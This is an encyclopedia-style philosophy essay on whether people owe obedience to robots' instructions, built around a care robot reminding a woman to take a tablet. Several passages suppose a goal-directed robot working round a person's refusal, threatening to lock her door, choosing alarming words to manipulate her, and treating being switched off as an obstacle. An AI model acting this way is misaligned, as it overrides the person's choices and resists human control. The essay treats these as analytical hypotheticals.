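# Whether people should obey a robot's instructions

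## What it would mean to owe a robot obedience

Robots and computer programs give people instructions at home, in hospitals, in cockpits and at work. Whether anyone ought to follow an instruction because a machine gave it is a question for moral, political and legal philosophy. It grows out of a much older question about how one party's instruction can give another party a duty. Philosophers have mostly asked this about parents, employers, army officers and states, and only later about robots.

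A small domestic case raises the problem. Ruth is a competent adult who lives alone with a care robot. At two in the afternoon the robot says, "Take your tablet now." Ruth does not want to, because the tablet makes her drowsy and she would like to be awake when a friend visits at three.

Asking whether Ruth should obey the robot runs together four questions:

1. Is taking the tablet good for her?
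2. Do the robot's words give her evidence that it is?
3. Do the words put her under a duty to take it?
4. May anyone make her take it?

These questions can have different answers. If the robot's clock has failed and it speaks at random hours, the tablet may still be good for Ruth, but the robot's words are no evidence of that. If the robot has a good record, its words are good evidence, but she may still be as free to ignore them as she is to ignore an accurate weather forecast. A duty to obey also doesn't settle whether force is allowed. Owens points out in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that a parent may have the right to tell a child to stay at home, but whether the parent may use threats or force to keep the child there is a further question. Force may also be justified without authority. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas (2011) repeat the legal philosopher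 Joseph Raz's example of someone who knocks out people with a dangerous disease and locks them up to protect the public. That person may be right to do it, but has exercised no authority over them. In Ruth's case, any argument for force must also overcome a competent adult's right to refuse treatment.

Suppose Ruth does take the tablet. She may have remembered the dose herself, be tired of the reminders, or find the robot slightly frightening. Taking it for any of these reasons is compliance, which means doing what one was told for whatever reason. Obedience is narrower. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), described it as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". Counting swallowed tablets would therefore not measure obedience in Wolff's sense, or show whether Ruth had a duty.

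### Advice, requests, commands and threats

"Take your tablet now" is a directive, an utterance or signal meant to get someone to do something. Directives differ in what they add to the reasons a person already has, and this one could be any of several kinds.

*Reason-Giving and the Law*, by the legal philosopher David Enoch, distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason. The first is to point out a reason the person already has, as when a man is about to tell off a colleague and a friend warns him what the scene will do to the department. The second, which Enoch calls triggering, is to change the facts so that an existing reason applies. When a grocer raises the price of milk, a customer's standing reason to save money now counts against buying it. The third is what Enoch calls robust reason-giving, as when a writer asks you to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest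 you. You had no reason to read it before, and now you do, apparently because the writer asked.

Ruth's robot could plainly do the first two. It might report that her blood pressure was high this morning. It might also be set to telephone her daughter after every missed dose, which would give Ruth a new reason to take the tablet because she already wishes not to worry her daughter. It is much less clear whether the robot could do the third, robust reason-giving. Enoch suspects that this is a special case of triggering, distinguished by the speaker's intentions. The speaker must intend to give the hearer a reason, communicate that intention, and intend the reason to depend on the hearer's recognising that intention. A pill reminder may well lack such intentions.

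Advice gives a person at least some evidence about what she has reason to do. Owens thinks it is meant to do more than change beliefs, since a patient who believes her doctor that she should go to hospital but stays at home out of fear has not taken the doctor's advice. The doctor still cannot turn the advice into an order, and Owens calls the phrase "doctor's orders" a "grumpy metaphor". A patient can have a duty to follow advice, but the adviser's wish to bind her is not the source of that duty. She may owe it to her family to stay healthy, or have promised her insurer that she would follow the advice. If Ruth has promised her daughter that she will take her tablets, that promise gives her the duty to take them at two o'clock, and the robot only tells her the time.

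A request seems to add a reason of its own, but philosophers disagree about whether it does. According to Lewis, in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, requests create new reasons that are in some sense discretionary, so the hearer can reasonably decline. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, defends the view that a request only reveals information. When someone asks for the salt, you learn that they want it, and you would have had the same reason to pass it if you had found out some other way. Weltman admits that "almost nobody likes" this account. In its favour he offers a case in which a man asks Val for a book only because a third person has offered him five dollars to ask. Weltman argues that if Val doesn't know about the money, she still has a reason to hand over the book, although the man has none of the intentions that Enoch requires. The dispute matters more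 when the request comes from a robot than when it comes from a dinner guest. On Weltman's account, a "please" from the robot could give Ruth a reason without any intention behind it, but only through the information it gave her, for instance that the dose is due or that her doctor wants her to take it.

Owens defines commanding someone as communicating an intention to put them under an obligation by that very communication. He says an obligation keeps certain considerations out of a person's deliberation and leaves them open to blame if they don't act. A friend's request for help with moving house can also oblige you, as a matter of loyalty. But if the friend instructed you to help, you would be puzzled and dismayed, and might take the instruction as grounds for refusing.

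Owens adds a consequence that he thinks Raz misses. When an officer gives a soldier a binding order to confiscate a car, the owner's complaint should go to the officer. The soldier still answers for some things, such as identifying the officer correctly, checking that the order falls within the officer's remit, and not wrecking the car, but he doesn't answer for the confiscation itself. Critics reply that nobody can shift blame by declaration, because blame depends on what a person knew and why she acted. Owens answers that if a declaration can change what people are obliged to do, it is unsurprising that it can also change who answers for it. If he is right, and Ruth takes her two o'clock dose in obedience to a robot, somebody else would have to answer for her taking it if the dose turned out to be a mistake. With a robot in the officer's place, it is hard to say who that would be.

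A threat can be phrased as a command. When a bank robber says "hand over the money", the cashier has a very good reason to do it. But the robber doesn't claim a right to the money, and the cashier has no duty to hand it over. If the robot said "Take your tablet or I will keep the front door locked", the threat would change Ruth's reasons much as a change in the price of milk changes a customer's reasons for buying it.

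### Authority and the reasons it gives

Practical authority is the power to put someone under a duty to act by telling them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that sets a 55-mile-per-hour limit on a highway and so puts drivers under a duty to keep to it. Theoretical authority is expertise, which gives other people reason to believe what the expert says without putting them under a duty to act on it. A doctor's diagnosis is the usual example. Ruth's robot could be right about medicines far more often than she is and still have only theoretical authority. One of the main disputes in the field is whether better judgement can ever amount to practical authority, and Raz's theory is the best-known argument that it can.

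Some philosophers doubt that practical authority makes sense at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Heidi Hurd treats political authorities as theoretical authorities on the duties people already have. If she is right, neither the robot nor a parliament can create a duty for Ruth, and the interesting question is which is the better guide to the duties she already has.

Another distinction is between authority that people accept and authority that binds them. If a man in a reflective vest waves cars round an accident and every driver follows his signals, he has de facto authority, which people in fact accept or obey, even if he has no official role. A police officer who takes over from him has legitimate authority, which means that the officer's directives bind the people they address (unless philosophical anarchists are right that no state is legitimate). Writers outside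 political philosophy, following Max Weber, often call an authority "legitimate" when people by and large accept it as having the right to rule, which is roughly what philosophers mean by "de facto". So if a survey found that most patients regarded a care robot as a legitimate authority, a philosopher would treat the result as evidence of de facto authority.

Machines may well acquire authority of that kind. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) predicts that AI systems could gain an "informal authority" from users' beliefs about their competence, even if institutions deny them formal authority. The prediction doesn't settle whether Ruth has a duty to obey.

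Two further terms describe the reasons that a legitimate authority gives. The first is "content-independent", which means that the reason comes from the source of the directive, whatever the directive requires. A driver on the 55-mile-an-hour road would have had the same kind of reason to keep to 50 if the state had set that limit. A rough test for Ruth is whether the robot's instruction gives her any reason to take the tablet apart from the tablet's benefits to her health. If it does not, the robot was at most a source of evidence.

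The second term, "pre-emptive", comes from Raz and describes a reason that replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. He analyses it as a content-independent reason to do something, combined with a second-order reason not to act on certain considerations for or against doing it. For example, a manager tells an employee to do one job before another. The employee thinks the other order would be more efficient but should not act on that thought, because weighing efficiency was the manager's task. The employee may still act on the thought that the job is dangerous, because the manager has no authority to decide that.

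If the robot's directive were pre-emptive, Ruth would have to leave her drowsiness and her friend's visit out of her decision altogether. She could presumably still consider a suspicion that the robot had picked up the wrong box. Some theorists reject Raz's view and hold that authoritative directives are simply very weighty reasons. Ruth may then still count the visit, which could outweigh the directive if it were important enough.

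Pre-emption also depends on people being able to identify what a directive requires without weighing the underlying reasons again. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), on generative AI and the making of law, takes this condition from Raz. "Take your tablet now" easily meets it, whereas "Do whatever is medically best" would leave Ruth to weigh the medical reasons herself.

### Asimov's Second Law and the reverse question

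Most writing on robots and obedience is about when robots should obey people. Isaac Asimov set this pattern in "Runaround", a 1942 science-fiction story that introduced his Three Laws of Robotics, none of which requires a person to obey a robot. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.

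Later authors have mostly argued over the exceptions. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, writing in The Conversation, imagines an elder-care robot whose forgetful owner tells it to wash clothes that have just been washed, and concludes that robots must sometimes be able to refuse. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), "authority" means the permission a user grants to an AI agent, which must follow lawful instructions and stay within that permission. The starkest recent example of an obedient AI is in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), which includes a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI system, modelled on Aristotle's remarks about the natural slave. Its agent "does not set its own goals or values" and treats the human user as the source of practical judgement. Even *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?* (Hedlund and Persson, 2024), which applies the Laws to the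 people who build, sell and use AI, would have those people obey the Laws and not a machine's orders.

Ruth's question does come up, more often in passing. A reader of WIRED's advice column, uneasy about police robots that carry weapons and conduct surveillance, asked O'Gieblyn (2021) whether people have any moral obligation to obey one. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, notes that several philosophers expect robots to become moral mentors that tell people what to do, though his own subject is paternalism, which is interference with people against their will for their own good. Reversing the Second Law doesn't answer Ruth's question. If machines can have duties, a robot's duty to obey its owner would not imply that the owner never has a duty to do as the robot says. Similarly, a chauffeur's duty to follow his employer's directions doesn't settle whether she should get out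 when he shouts that the car is on fire.

Several kinds of evidence bear on her case. Philosophical argument can show what would have to be true of a robot, or of the people behind it, for her to have a duty to obey it. Law and medical ethics show which duties and powers institutions already recognise, though a legal duty may not be a moral one. Formal models represent the person and the machine as decision-makers with goals and incomplete information, and can show when the person would be better off deferring, if the model's assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments, some based on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience to a human experimenter, measure how often people comply with a robot and what makes them stop. Experiments and surveys on refusing robots and switching them off show how willing people are to overrule a machine, and what they think it is permissible to do to it. Records of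 machines used in medicine, aviation and the workplace show what happens when people follow or ignore instructions with real stakes.

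## Whether a robot can give an order: tools, agents and speech acts

Nobody can obey an order that was never given, so Ruth's question depends partly on whether a robot can give one. Many devices could get her to take her tablet at two o'clock, but most of them, such as an alarm clock, clearly don't give orders. We can start with the clock and add abilities one at a time to see whether it ever gives an order.

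### From an alarm clock to a robot with a goal

Suppose Ruth sets an alarm clock for two to remind her to take a tablet. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) say that the simplest machines, such as levers and pulleys, have functions but pursue no goals. The clock belongs with them, since it rings in the same way whether or not she takes the tablet.

A more capable pill dispenser keeps its compartments locked, opens one at two o'clock and beeps until that compartment is empty. It has a goal in Green and Michel's sense, because it adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings until it reaches a certain state. Their examples include heat-seeking missiles and Roomba vacuum cleaners, and they add that we can explain what such machines do without attributing desires or plans to them. The dispenser's goal is an empty compartment, so it stops beeping even if Ruth drops the tablet into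 a plant pot.

A chatbot on Ruth's phone says "please take it". If she answers that the tablet makes her drowsy, it can explain what a missed dose might do, or suggest that she ask her doctor about a later time. But this chatbot has no task beyond the conversation, so if she closes the app, it doesn't try again.

The robot has the standing goal "keep Ruth healthy", which continues after a conversation ends. It can remind her again at ten past two, describe the risk of a stroke, telephone her daughter or propose that the friend come at five instead. "Take your tablet now" is one step among these, and the robot takes it because it predicts that the words will get the tablet swallowed. Ruth's compliance is a means to the robot's goal. The alarm clock served only her plan to take the tablet, so it has no further part to play once she decides to skip a dose. For the robot, her refusal is an obstacle,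 and a capable planner looks for ways round obstacles. (Being switched off would be another obstacle, which is covered later, with the formal models.) Ruth may even have given the robot this goal herself. If she did so in January, it is still working in June towards what she wanted then.

The clock is a tool, which serves whatever goal its user has at the moment of use. The robot is an agent, which pursues a goal over time and chooses its own steps, which may include instructing people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought this distinction into debates about AI safety in 2012. He described an agent as a system that works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A "tool AI" does the same calculation but only displays the result for a person to use or ignore, much as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. Karnofsky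 argued that this safer form could give people most of what they want from advanced AI.

The short post *Tools want to become agents* replies that, for many goals, the best plan an AI tool could suggest will turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This is because the AI is one of the resources the plan can use, and it may be the most capable one you have. The plan might make the AI an agent indirectly, by getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. If Ruth did whatever a health app advised, the app would in effect be acting through her.

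In the comments on the post, one person pointed out that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not prevent the plan from creating an agent. Another saw no problem, since someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get the route to Timbuktu. Both seem right about different tools. A program that can output any plan could output one for becoming an agent, which a program limited to routes cannot do. A third commenter asked what would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each addition "seems like a good idea at the time".

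What has happened since fits that worry fairly well. Companies now sell AI agents built on language models, which take a task, choose the steps and use other software to carry them out. A language model that runs the chatbot on Ruth's phone could also plan for her robot if it were given a standing goal, a memory and permission to make phone calls. At work, the person who receives the instructions may not be the user. Jason Thatcher, a professor of information systems quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026), observes that people often talk about AI as a tool, while more and more systems provide oversight or monitoring. Such a system can be the employer's tool without serving any goal of the worker it monitors.

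### What each device adds to Ruth's reasons

Enoch's three ways of giving reasons, which he first worked out in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), sort the devices differently. A speaker can show someone a reason they already have, trigger one by changing the facts, or create one "robustly" by intending to. The alarm clock only shows Ruth a reason, because she already had a reason to take the tablet at two and the alarm lets her know that it is two o'clock.

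The dispenser also triggers reasons. Ruth already has a reason to end irritating noises, so the beeping gives her a reason to empty the compartment. If the compartment locks again at half past two, she has a reason not to put it off.

The chatbot's "please" has the form of a request, which is Enoch's main example of creating a reason. On his account, though, the speaker must also have the right intentions. He remarks that an instrument that indicates danger gives you the same reason to act as a kind person who warns you. An instrument can't replace a person who makes a request in the same way. If the chatbot has no intentions, its "please" can only work as evidence or as a trigger.

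The robot's goal, "keep Ruth healthy", does not supply the missing intention, since it doesn't require that Ruth act *because* the robot asked. Enoch imagines two colleagues who read his draft after he asks them to. One reads it because he asked. The other doesn't care about him, but knows that the head of department overheard and wants to keep her happy. The request fully succeeds only with the first colleague. A threat, by contrast, succeeds completely even if the victim treats it as a mere warning of harm to come. The robot would meet its goal equally well if Ruth took the tablet because it asked, because the reminders annoyed her, or because she dreaded a call to her daughter. By Enoch's test, its words are therefore closer to a threat or a warning than to a request. An engineer could add the objective that Ruth act because the robot asked.

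Even the right intention would not guarantee success. Enoch borrows from the philosopher David Estlund the case of a brutal dictator's young son who "orders" you to do something. The boy has no right to give orders, but if you ignore him, his father will hurt innocent people. You ought to do what the boy says, and the boy intends to give you a reason, but your duty comes entirely from the danger to those people. Similarly, if Ruth's insurer cancelled her cover whenever the robot reported a missed dose, she would have a strong reason to do as the robot said, but the robot would have no more authority than the boy.

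Becoming an agent can also make a device less useful in the simplest of the three ways, as a source of evidence. The clock rings at two because it is two, but a robot that chooses its sentences for their effect on Ruth may choose an alarming one because alarming her is effective. Before she treats its words as evidence, she needs some assurance that its designers also constrained it to tell the truth.

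### What an order requires

Philosophers of language analyse the problem using speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as promising, warning and ordering. J. L. Austin, who developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, distinguished several acts within one utterance. When a ward sister tells a student nurse, "Take that trolley to ward six", she utters a sentence with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), gives an order (the illocutionary act) and thereby gets the trolley moved (the perlocutionary act). Green and Michel's test for an illocutionary act is that someone can perform it by saying, and meaning, that they are doing so. Ordering passes because "I order you to move" can be an order, but convincing fails because saying "I convince you" does not convince anyone. Ruth's robot can utter the sentence and can get the tablet taken, but it is disputed whether it can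 perform the illocutionary act of ordering.

John Searle, who built on Austin's work, gave each type of speech act its own conditions for success. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) explains that, on his view, a request and a command are both meant to influence what the hearer does but can differ in force, which depends on how far the speaker's intention binds the hearer.

Three conditions matter most for an order: the speaker's intention, the hearer's uptake and the speaker's position. The ward sister must mean to put the student under an obligation. Uptake means that the student recognises the sentence as an order and doesn't take it for a joke. The sister's position allows her to order the student to move the trolley, while a visitor who uses the same words can't. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming* (2011), which deals with programs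 that exchange messages classified as speech acts, also notes that some acts succeed only if speaker and hearer stand in a certain relationship.

Ruth can supply uptake by taking the robot's sentence as an order. But philosophers usually explain uptake as recognising what the speaker intends, and on that account she has made a mistake if the robot intends nothing.

### Whether a machine can mean it

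Green and Michel try to include machines by weakening the first condition. They replace intentions with objectives, an idea they take from the philosopher David Armstrong. You can have an objective while doubting that you will achieve it, and an objective, unlike some intentions, doesn't seem to require conscious experience.

An objective is still more than a Roomba's goal, because it involves a mental representation. Green and Michel describe a system that represents the instruction "Put the marble in the bowl" as a change to make in the world, tells marbles from dice, and can infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. They think it reasonable to say that the system has objectives if the best explanation of its behaviour includes such representations. The clock and the dispenser clearly fail this test, but a robot that plans Ruth's care might well pass it.

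Green and Michel's second step is to treat the machine as a proxy, someone who speaks on another's behalf. A spokeswoman can announce that the city council approves the money for a bus station even if she voted against it, and the approval is the council's. Likewise, a tax official who writes to demand an unpaid $198 speaks for the state of Missouri. Green and Michel then replace the official with machines. "Traffic I" is an automatic camera system that posts speeding fines. It conveys the information that a driver owes 50 euros, but they doubt that it asserts anything, because it has no objectives. "RobotCop" is an imagined police robot that stops speeding drivers, asks about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They conclude that RobotCop would perform speech acts, including directives, on the police department's behalf. They claim only that such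 a machine is technologically possible, and in 2022 they knew of no one who had built one.

As stated, the argument covers too many machines. Its main premise is that a machine performs a speech act whenever it conveys information as a proxy and stays within the commitments of its principal, the person or body it speaks for. Traffic I does this, so it would perform speech acts after all. The premise has to be limited to machines with objectives, and the argument is then only as strong as the case for attributing objectives to a given machine. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot perform speech acts because doing so requires understanding other minds, which is a kind of causal understanding, and these models cannot learn causal relations. The claim about causal relations concerns how present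 systems learn, so even if it is correct, the argument would not rule out other machines.

Orders may be among the easier speech acts for a machine, because even a human officer can give a good order without feeling anything about it. Green and Michel doubt that their approach extends to apologies, since a sincere apology requires regret and a machine without feelings has none.

But if Green and Michel are right about RobotCop, its directives carry the police department's authority, and a proxy for someone without authority has none. Ruth's robot might speak for its manufacturer, her daughter or her doctor. None of them can order her to take a tablet, and her doctor can only advise her. Giving the robot objectives doesn't give it the authority to order her either.

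### Orders without an intention behind them

Some philosophers would rather drop the intention condition than look for something in the machine that satisfies it. Workplace emails give them a practical reason. In an abstract circulated by Cox (2025) in the *University of Sydney Philosophy Seminar Series*, the philosopher Chris Cousens notes that thousands of United States government employees had recently lost their jobs by email, and that a language model may now have written such a message.

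Suppose an employee receives an email that says "Work Thursday instead of Friday", and she can't tell whether her manager or a program wrote it. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, sees two options. People could treat an email as an order only when they know that a human wrote it, which would preserve the theory that orders require intention but make it hard to give orders or make promises and job offers online. Or they could treat the machine's emails as orders too, and drop the requirement of intention. Cousens prefers the second option. He argues that the force of an utterance depends on what it adds to the "conversational score", the philosopher David Lewis's term for the running record of what the people in a conversation have said and may take for granted. On this view, if the email changes what everyone treats as settled about the rota, it has the force of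 an order, whatever produced it.

This account fits offices rather well, but it doesn't handle fraud well. A forged email from the "manager" changes what everyone treats as settled until somebody spots the forgery, yet the employee was never obliged to obey the forger. The account therefore needs a rule about who is entitled to change the score, which brings back the position condition. When the program's email does bind the employee, it is probably because her employer is entitled to set the rota and has let the program do it.

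Law offers an even clearer case of binding words that nobody intended in detail. *The Death of the Legal Author*, by Julieta Rabanos and Bojan Spaić, opens with an ordinance adopted by the 35-member city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil. In November 2023, councilman Ramiro Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written the entire text from a 49-word prompt. He had kept this quiet because he expected that the proposal would otherwise never reach a vote. Rabanos and Spaić conclude that legal text needs no intention behind it and that courts can interpret it without one, though legal philosophers have often assumed that a law expresses the intention of the authority that made it. Custom partly supports their conclusion, since it can become law through many acts that nobody meant as lawmaking.

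They may well be right about the text, but the ordinance bound the people of Porto Alegre because the council adopted it. The same words bound nobody when they were in Rosário's chat window the day before. Rabanos and Spaić themselves list dependence on the norms of a legal system among the elements of legal authority. If intention isn't needed, authority depends more on those norms, and in Porto Alegre they gave the council the power to make ordinances. Likewise, "Take your tablet now" doesn't bind Ruth unless somebody with authority over her has adopted it.

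### Persons, and who answers for the order

Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, thinks that the source of a directive matters. For a "telling" to be authoritative, it must tell people what to do and give them both reasons and obligations to comply. Those who issue it must be personal and rational beings who claim a right to do so, within a system that the people it governs accept or at least tolerate. They must also have the power to impose their will, backed by the threat of a penalty. A robot that controlled Ruth's front door might be able to impose its will and penalize her, but if it isn't a person, its telling is not authoritative in Himma's view.

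The requirement of personal beings doesn't exclude people who issue orders through a machine, as a court does when its computer prints a summons. It is also open to revision, because Himma is describing how people use the word "authority" and accepts that truths of this kind can change when usage changes. It is the only item on his list that plays no part in his argument that authority needs sanctions, so someone could drop it and keep that argument. Speakers at the AAP (2026) conference, a July meeting of philosophers, went further about the word "speaks", arguing that whether machines really speak is not worth asking and that the useful question is how we should go on using the word. That may be good advice for linguists, but it gives Ruth less help, because a community could start calling the robot's utterances "orders" tomorrow without giving her any new duty.

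She might do better to ask who would be accountable to her for the order. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), points out that speech creates obligations between particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you have a complaint against me that your neighbours don't have.

Philip Nickel proposed in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) that law or convention could assign responsibility for a machine's speech to somebody else. Löhr agrees that this works for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. He then imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner and comes with a manual that warns of early mistakes. You tell it to turn the oven on at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. Amazon says the device isn't defective and is still learning. Its engineers couldn't have predicted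 the error. According to Löhr, nobody is then answerable to you for the broken commitment. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak and that we have no language for what they do.

The example doesn't quite show that Amazon is free of responsibility. A company that chooses to sell a device that learns by making mistakes in people's kitchens can be held responsible for that choice, and the case for doing so is stronger if the mistakes are about medicine. We also have more of the vocabulary we need than Löhr fears. Green and Michel's account of signalling already describes a machine that conveys information without asserting anything, and a cautious speaker can say that Alexa displayed a message. In Löhr's sample conversations, every directive runs from the user to the machine. An order in the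 other direction makes his difficulty worse. On Owens's view, described earlier, the person who gives a binding order takes over responsibility for the act. If a robot's order leaves nobody in that position, Ruth would be giving up her own judgement about the tablet with no one to complain to if it harmed her, which is a good reason for her not to treat the robot's words as an order.

### What the words can still do

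Even if the robot can't give orders, "Take your tablet now" can still be useful to Ruth. She may learn from it that the dose is due, as she could from a coloured light. If she knew about the dose but had forgotten, the words remind her of a reason she already had, even if she never decides whether the robot meant anything by them.

The robot may also be relaying someone else's words, in which case Ruth needs to know who sent the message and whether it has been altered. A driver who receives an automatic speeding fine owes the money because of the traffic law and the public body that enforces it, whether or not the camera system performed a speech act. If the message to Ruth comes from her doctor, it is advice, just as it would be if the doctor gave it in the surgery.

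## The argument from better judgement

Ruth's robot may be much better than she is at working out when she should take her tablets. If so, she would be wise to listen to it. Joseph Raz, whose idea of pre-emptive reasons came up earlier, developed a theory of authority that might support the stronger conclusion that she has a duty to do as it says. Raz was writing mainly about governments and laws, so applying his theory to a care robot stretches it. Let's assume, for the sake of argument, that the robot can give an order.

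### Raz's service conception

Raz was partly answering Robert Paul Wolff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolff held that a rational person has an inviolable duty to act on her own moral assessment, which rules out doing something merely because someone tells her to. Raz replied that people who insist on their own judgement sometimes act worse as a result. A woman who knows that she muddles her tablets can decide, on her own judgement, to let something more reliable determine when she takes them.

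Raz called his theory the service conception because he thought an authority serves people by helping them act on reasons they already have. It begins with the dependence thesis, that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Citizens, for example, already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a tax law sets the amount. Ruth's reasons include her risk of a stroke, her drowsiness and her wish to be awake for her friend. If a robot tried to raise its maker's sales by telling her to take tablets, it would break this rule.

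According to the normal justification thesis, someone has authority over you if you are likely to act better on your reasons by accepting their directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz called this justification "normal" because people sometimes accept authority on other grounds. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, compares this to taking advice. You might take a friend's advice to spare her feelings, but the normal reason for taking advice is that it is likely to be sound.

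Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, recounts Raz's example of a pharmacologist who should think for herself about which drugs are safe to take but should defer to the law in fields she knows less well. Ruth's robot might have authority over the timing of her tablets but not over her choice of friends. It might have no authority over a neighbour who used to be a pharmacist.

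The third part is the pre-emption thesis, that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons. Placani (2021) notes in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz compared this to the legal rule that stops the same parties from reopening a case a court has decided. If the robot took Ruth's drowsiness into account before it spoke, she would be counting it twice by weighing it against the directive.

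In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible and that it might look too thin, and he included two further conditions. The independence condition limits authority to matters where doing what you have good reason to do is more important than deciding for yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Alf, whose government employs psychologists who could choose better friends for him than he does, but it may still be better for him to choose his own. The knowability condition says that people must be able to find out that the authority meets the other conditions.

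Applied to Ruth, the argument looks like this:

1. Ruth has reasons for and against taking her tablets whatever the robot says, such as her risk of a stroke and her wish to stay awake for her friend.
2. The robot bases its directives about her tablets on those reasons.
3. Ruth is likely to act better on those reasons if she accepts the robot's directives as binding than if she weighs the reasons herself.
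4. In this matter, it is more important that she act well on her reasons than that she decide for herself.
5. Ruth can find out that premises 3 and 4 are true.
6. If premises 1 to 5 are true, the robot's directives bind her. Each one gives her a reason to do what it requires and replaces the reasons that the robot has already taken into account.
7. So when the robot says "Take your tablet now", Ruth has a duty to take it, and she may not skip it because of the drowsiness or the visit.

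Premise 6 is slightly stronger than Raz's own claim, since he allowed that other moral considerations might also matter.

### A thousand doses

An invented example shows what premise 3 could mean in practice. Suppose that Ruth faces 1,000 decisions about whether to take a dose. Left to herself, she gets 150 of them wrong. The robot gets 40 wrong, but 25 of those 40 mistakes are obvious to her, because the robot is telling her to take a dose that she has already taken. Her results depend on how she treats its directives:

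| What Ruth does | Errors in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Decides everything herself | 150 |
| Always follows the robot | 40 |
| Overrides only the 25 obvious mistakes | 15 |
| Overrides those 25 and also 30 correct directives | 45 |

The gap between 150 and 40 is a strong case for deferring. Even in the last row, where Ruth overrides too often, she makes less than a third of the errors she would make alone.

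The other rows show when overriding reduces errors. Each time she catches a mistake she removes an error, and each time she rejects a correct directive she adds one. With 25 mistakes to catch, she breaks even at 25 wrong overrides, and at 30 she would have made fewer errors by always following the robot. This count treats all errors as equally bad, and they may not be. If a double dose did five times as much harm as any other error, always following the robot would do as much harm as 140 ordinary errors (25 × 5, plus the other 15). Overriding, even with 30 unnecessary refusals, would do as much as 45.

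So Ruth shouldn't let the robot's instructions replace every reason she has, and Raz didn't think people should treat authorities that way. He allowed people to disobey a clearly mistaken directive, as long as they can see the mistake without going back over all the reasons. A directive also replaces only some of a person's reasons. The robot doesn't know about the tablet Ruth took at noon, so she can still act on that reason. Better still, she can tell the robot about the tablet and let it decide again.

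The 30 wrong overrides explain why Raz wanted to keep the exceptions narrow. If Ruth reopens the question whenever a tablet seems inconvenient, she goes back to relying on the judgement with which she made 150 errors.

### Excluding reasons or weighing them

Himma thinks people can often get the benefits of an authority by giving its directives great weight, without letting it replace their judgement. As long as that works, he argues, self-interest favours keeping the freedom to act on your own assessment. He points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' advice against recent research, since a generalist can't keep up with every field. These patients may do best to accept the doctor's recommendation in most disagreements, but giving it great weight is enough to achieve that.

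Quigley quotes Raz's answer to proposals like this. Raz's example is someone who treats an authority's reasons as 20 percent stronger than they seem to her. When she ends up agreeing with the authority, her error rate falls to the authority's. When she still disagrees, her error rate is as high as it was before, so she would do better to agree every time.

The dose example supports Raz if we assume that each decision is a yes or no and that Ruth's errors are independent of the robot's. Ruth and the robot will then disagree in 178 of every 1,000 cases, and the robot will be right in 144 of those. If all Ruth knows is that they disagree, she should go with the robot.

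Quigley replies that people often know more than that. Ruth remembers swallowing the noon tablet, which makes this disagreement unlike the others. To allow for bias, Quigley suggests that people might demand more confidence before disobeying, perhaps 75 percent instead of 51. Ruth could benefit from such a rule, since in the last row of the table she was right in only 25 of her 55 overrides, or about 45 percent.

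Quigley's main complaint is that Raz dealt with mistakes that are obvious and mistakes that are too hard to spot, but not with the many in between, which Quigley calls "suspicious". In early 2020, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks only for medical staff and for people who knew or strongly suspected they were infected. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic without medical credentials, argued in the *New York Times* that this advice was inconsistent and was better explained by a worry about supplies. She didn't need to know more about viruses than the agency to see the problem. Similarly, Ruth might notice that the robot told her on Monday never to take two tablets within six hours, and on Tuesday to take two within four. She doesn't know which instruction is right, but she should stop and ring a pharmacist.

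Quigley thinks pre-emption fails here, because Ruth has to consider whether the robot is reliable in this particular case, which means considering some of the reasons that its directive was supposed to replace. A defender of Raz could say that a contradiction between two instructions isn't one of the reasons the robot weighed, so Ruth may act on it. That seems right in this case, but Ruth often won't know what the robot took into account, and then she can't tell which of her reasons the directive has replaced.

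Quigley proposes that people obey out of habit. A commuter drives the same way to work each day without thinking about it, but chooses another route if she hears about roadworks. Ruth could likewise take her tablets when the robot tells her to, until something unusual makes her stop and think. At that point all her reasons count again, including the drowsiness. If she finds she knows too little to decide, she can still defer.

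The habit works only if she interrupts it for the right reasons. If she reconsiders every afternoon because she feels drowsy, she is back to deciding for herself. But with a good habit she would make the 15 errors in the table's third row, and she could have that habit without a duty to obey. Quigley leaves open whether what remains should still count as authority.

### Knowing that the robot is better

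I gave Ruth's error rates in the example, but in practice she would have to find them out. Placani gives three reasons to doubt that people can always know what Raz's theory requires them to know.

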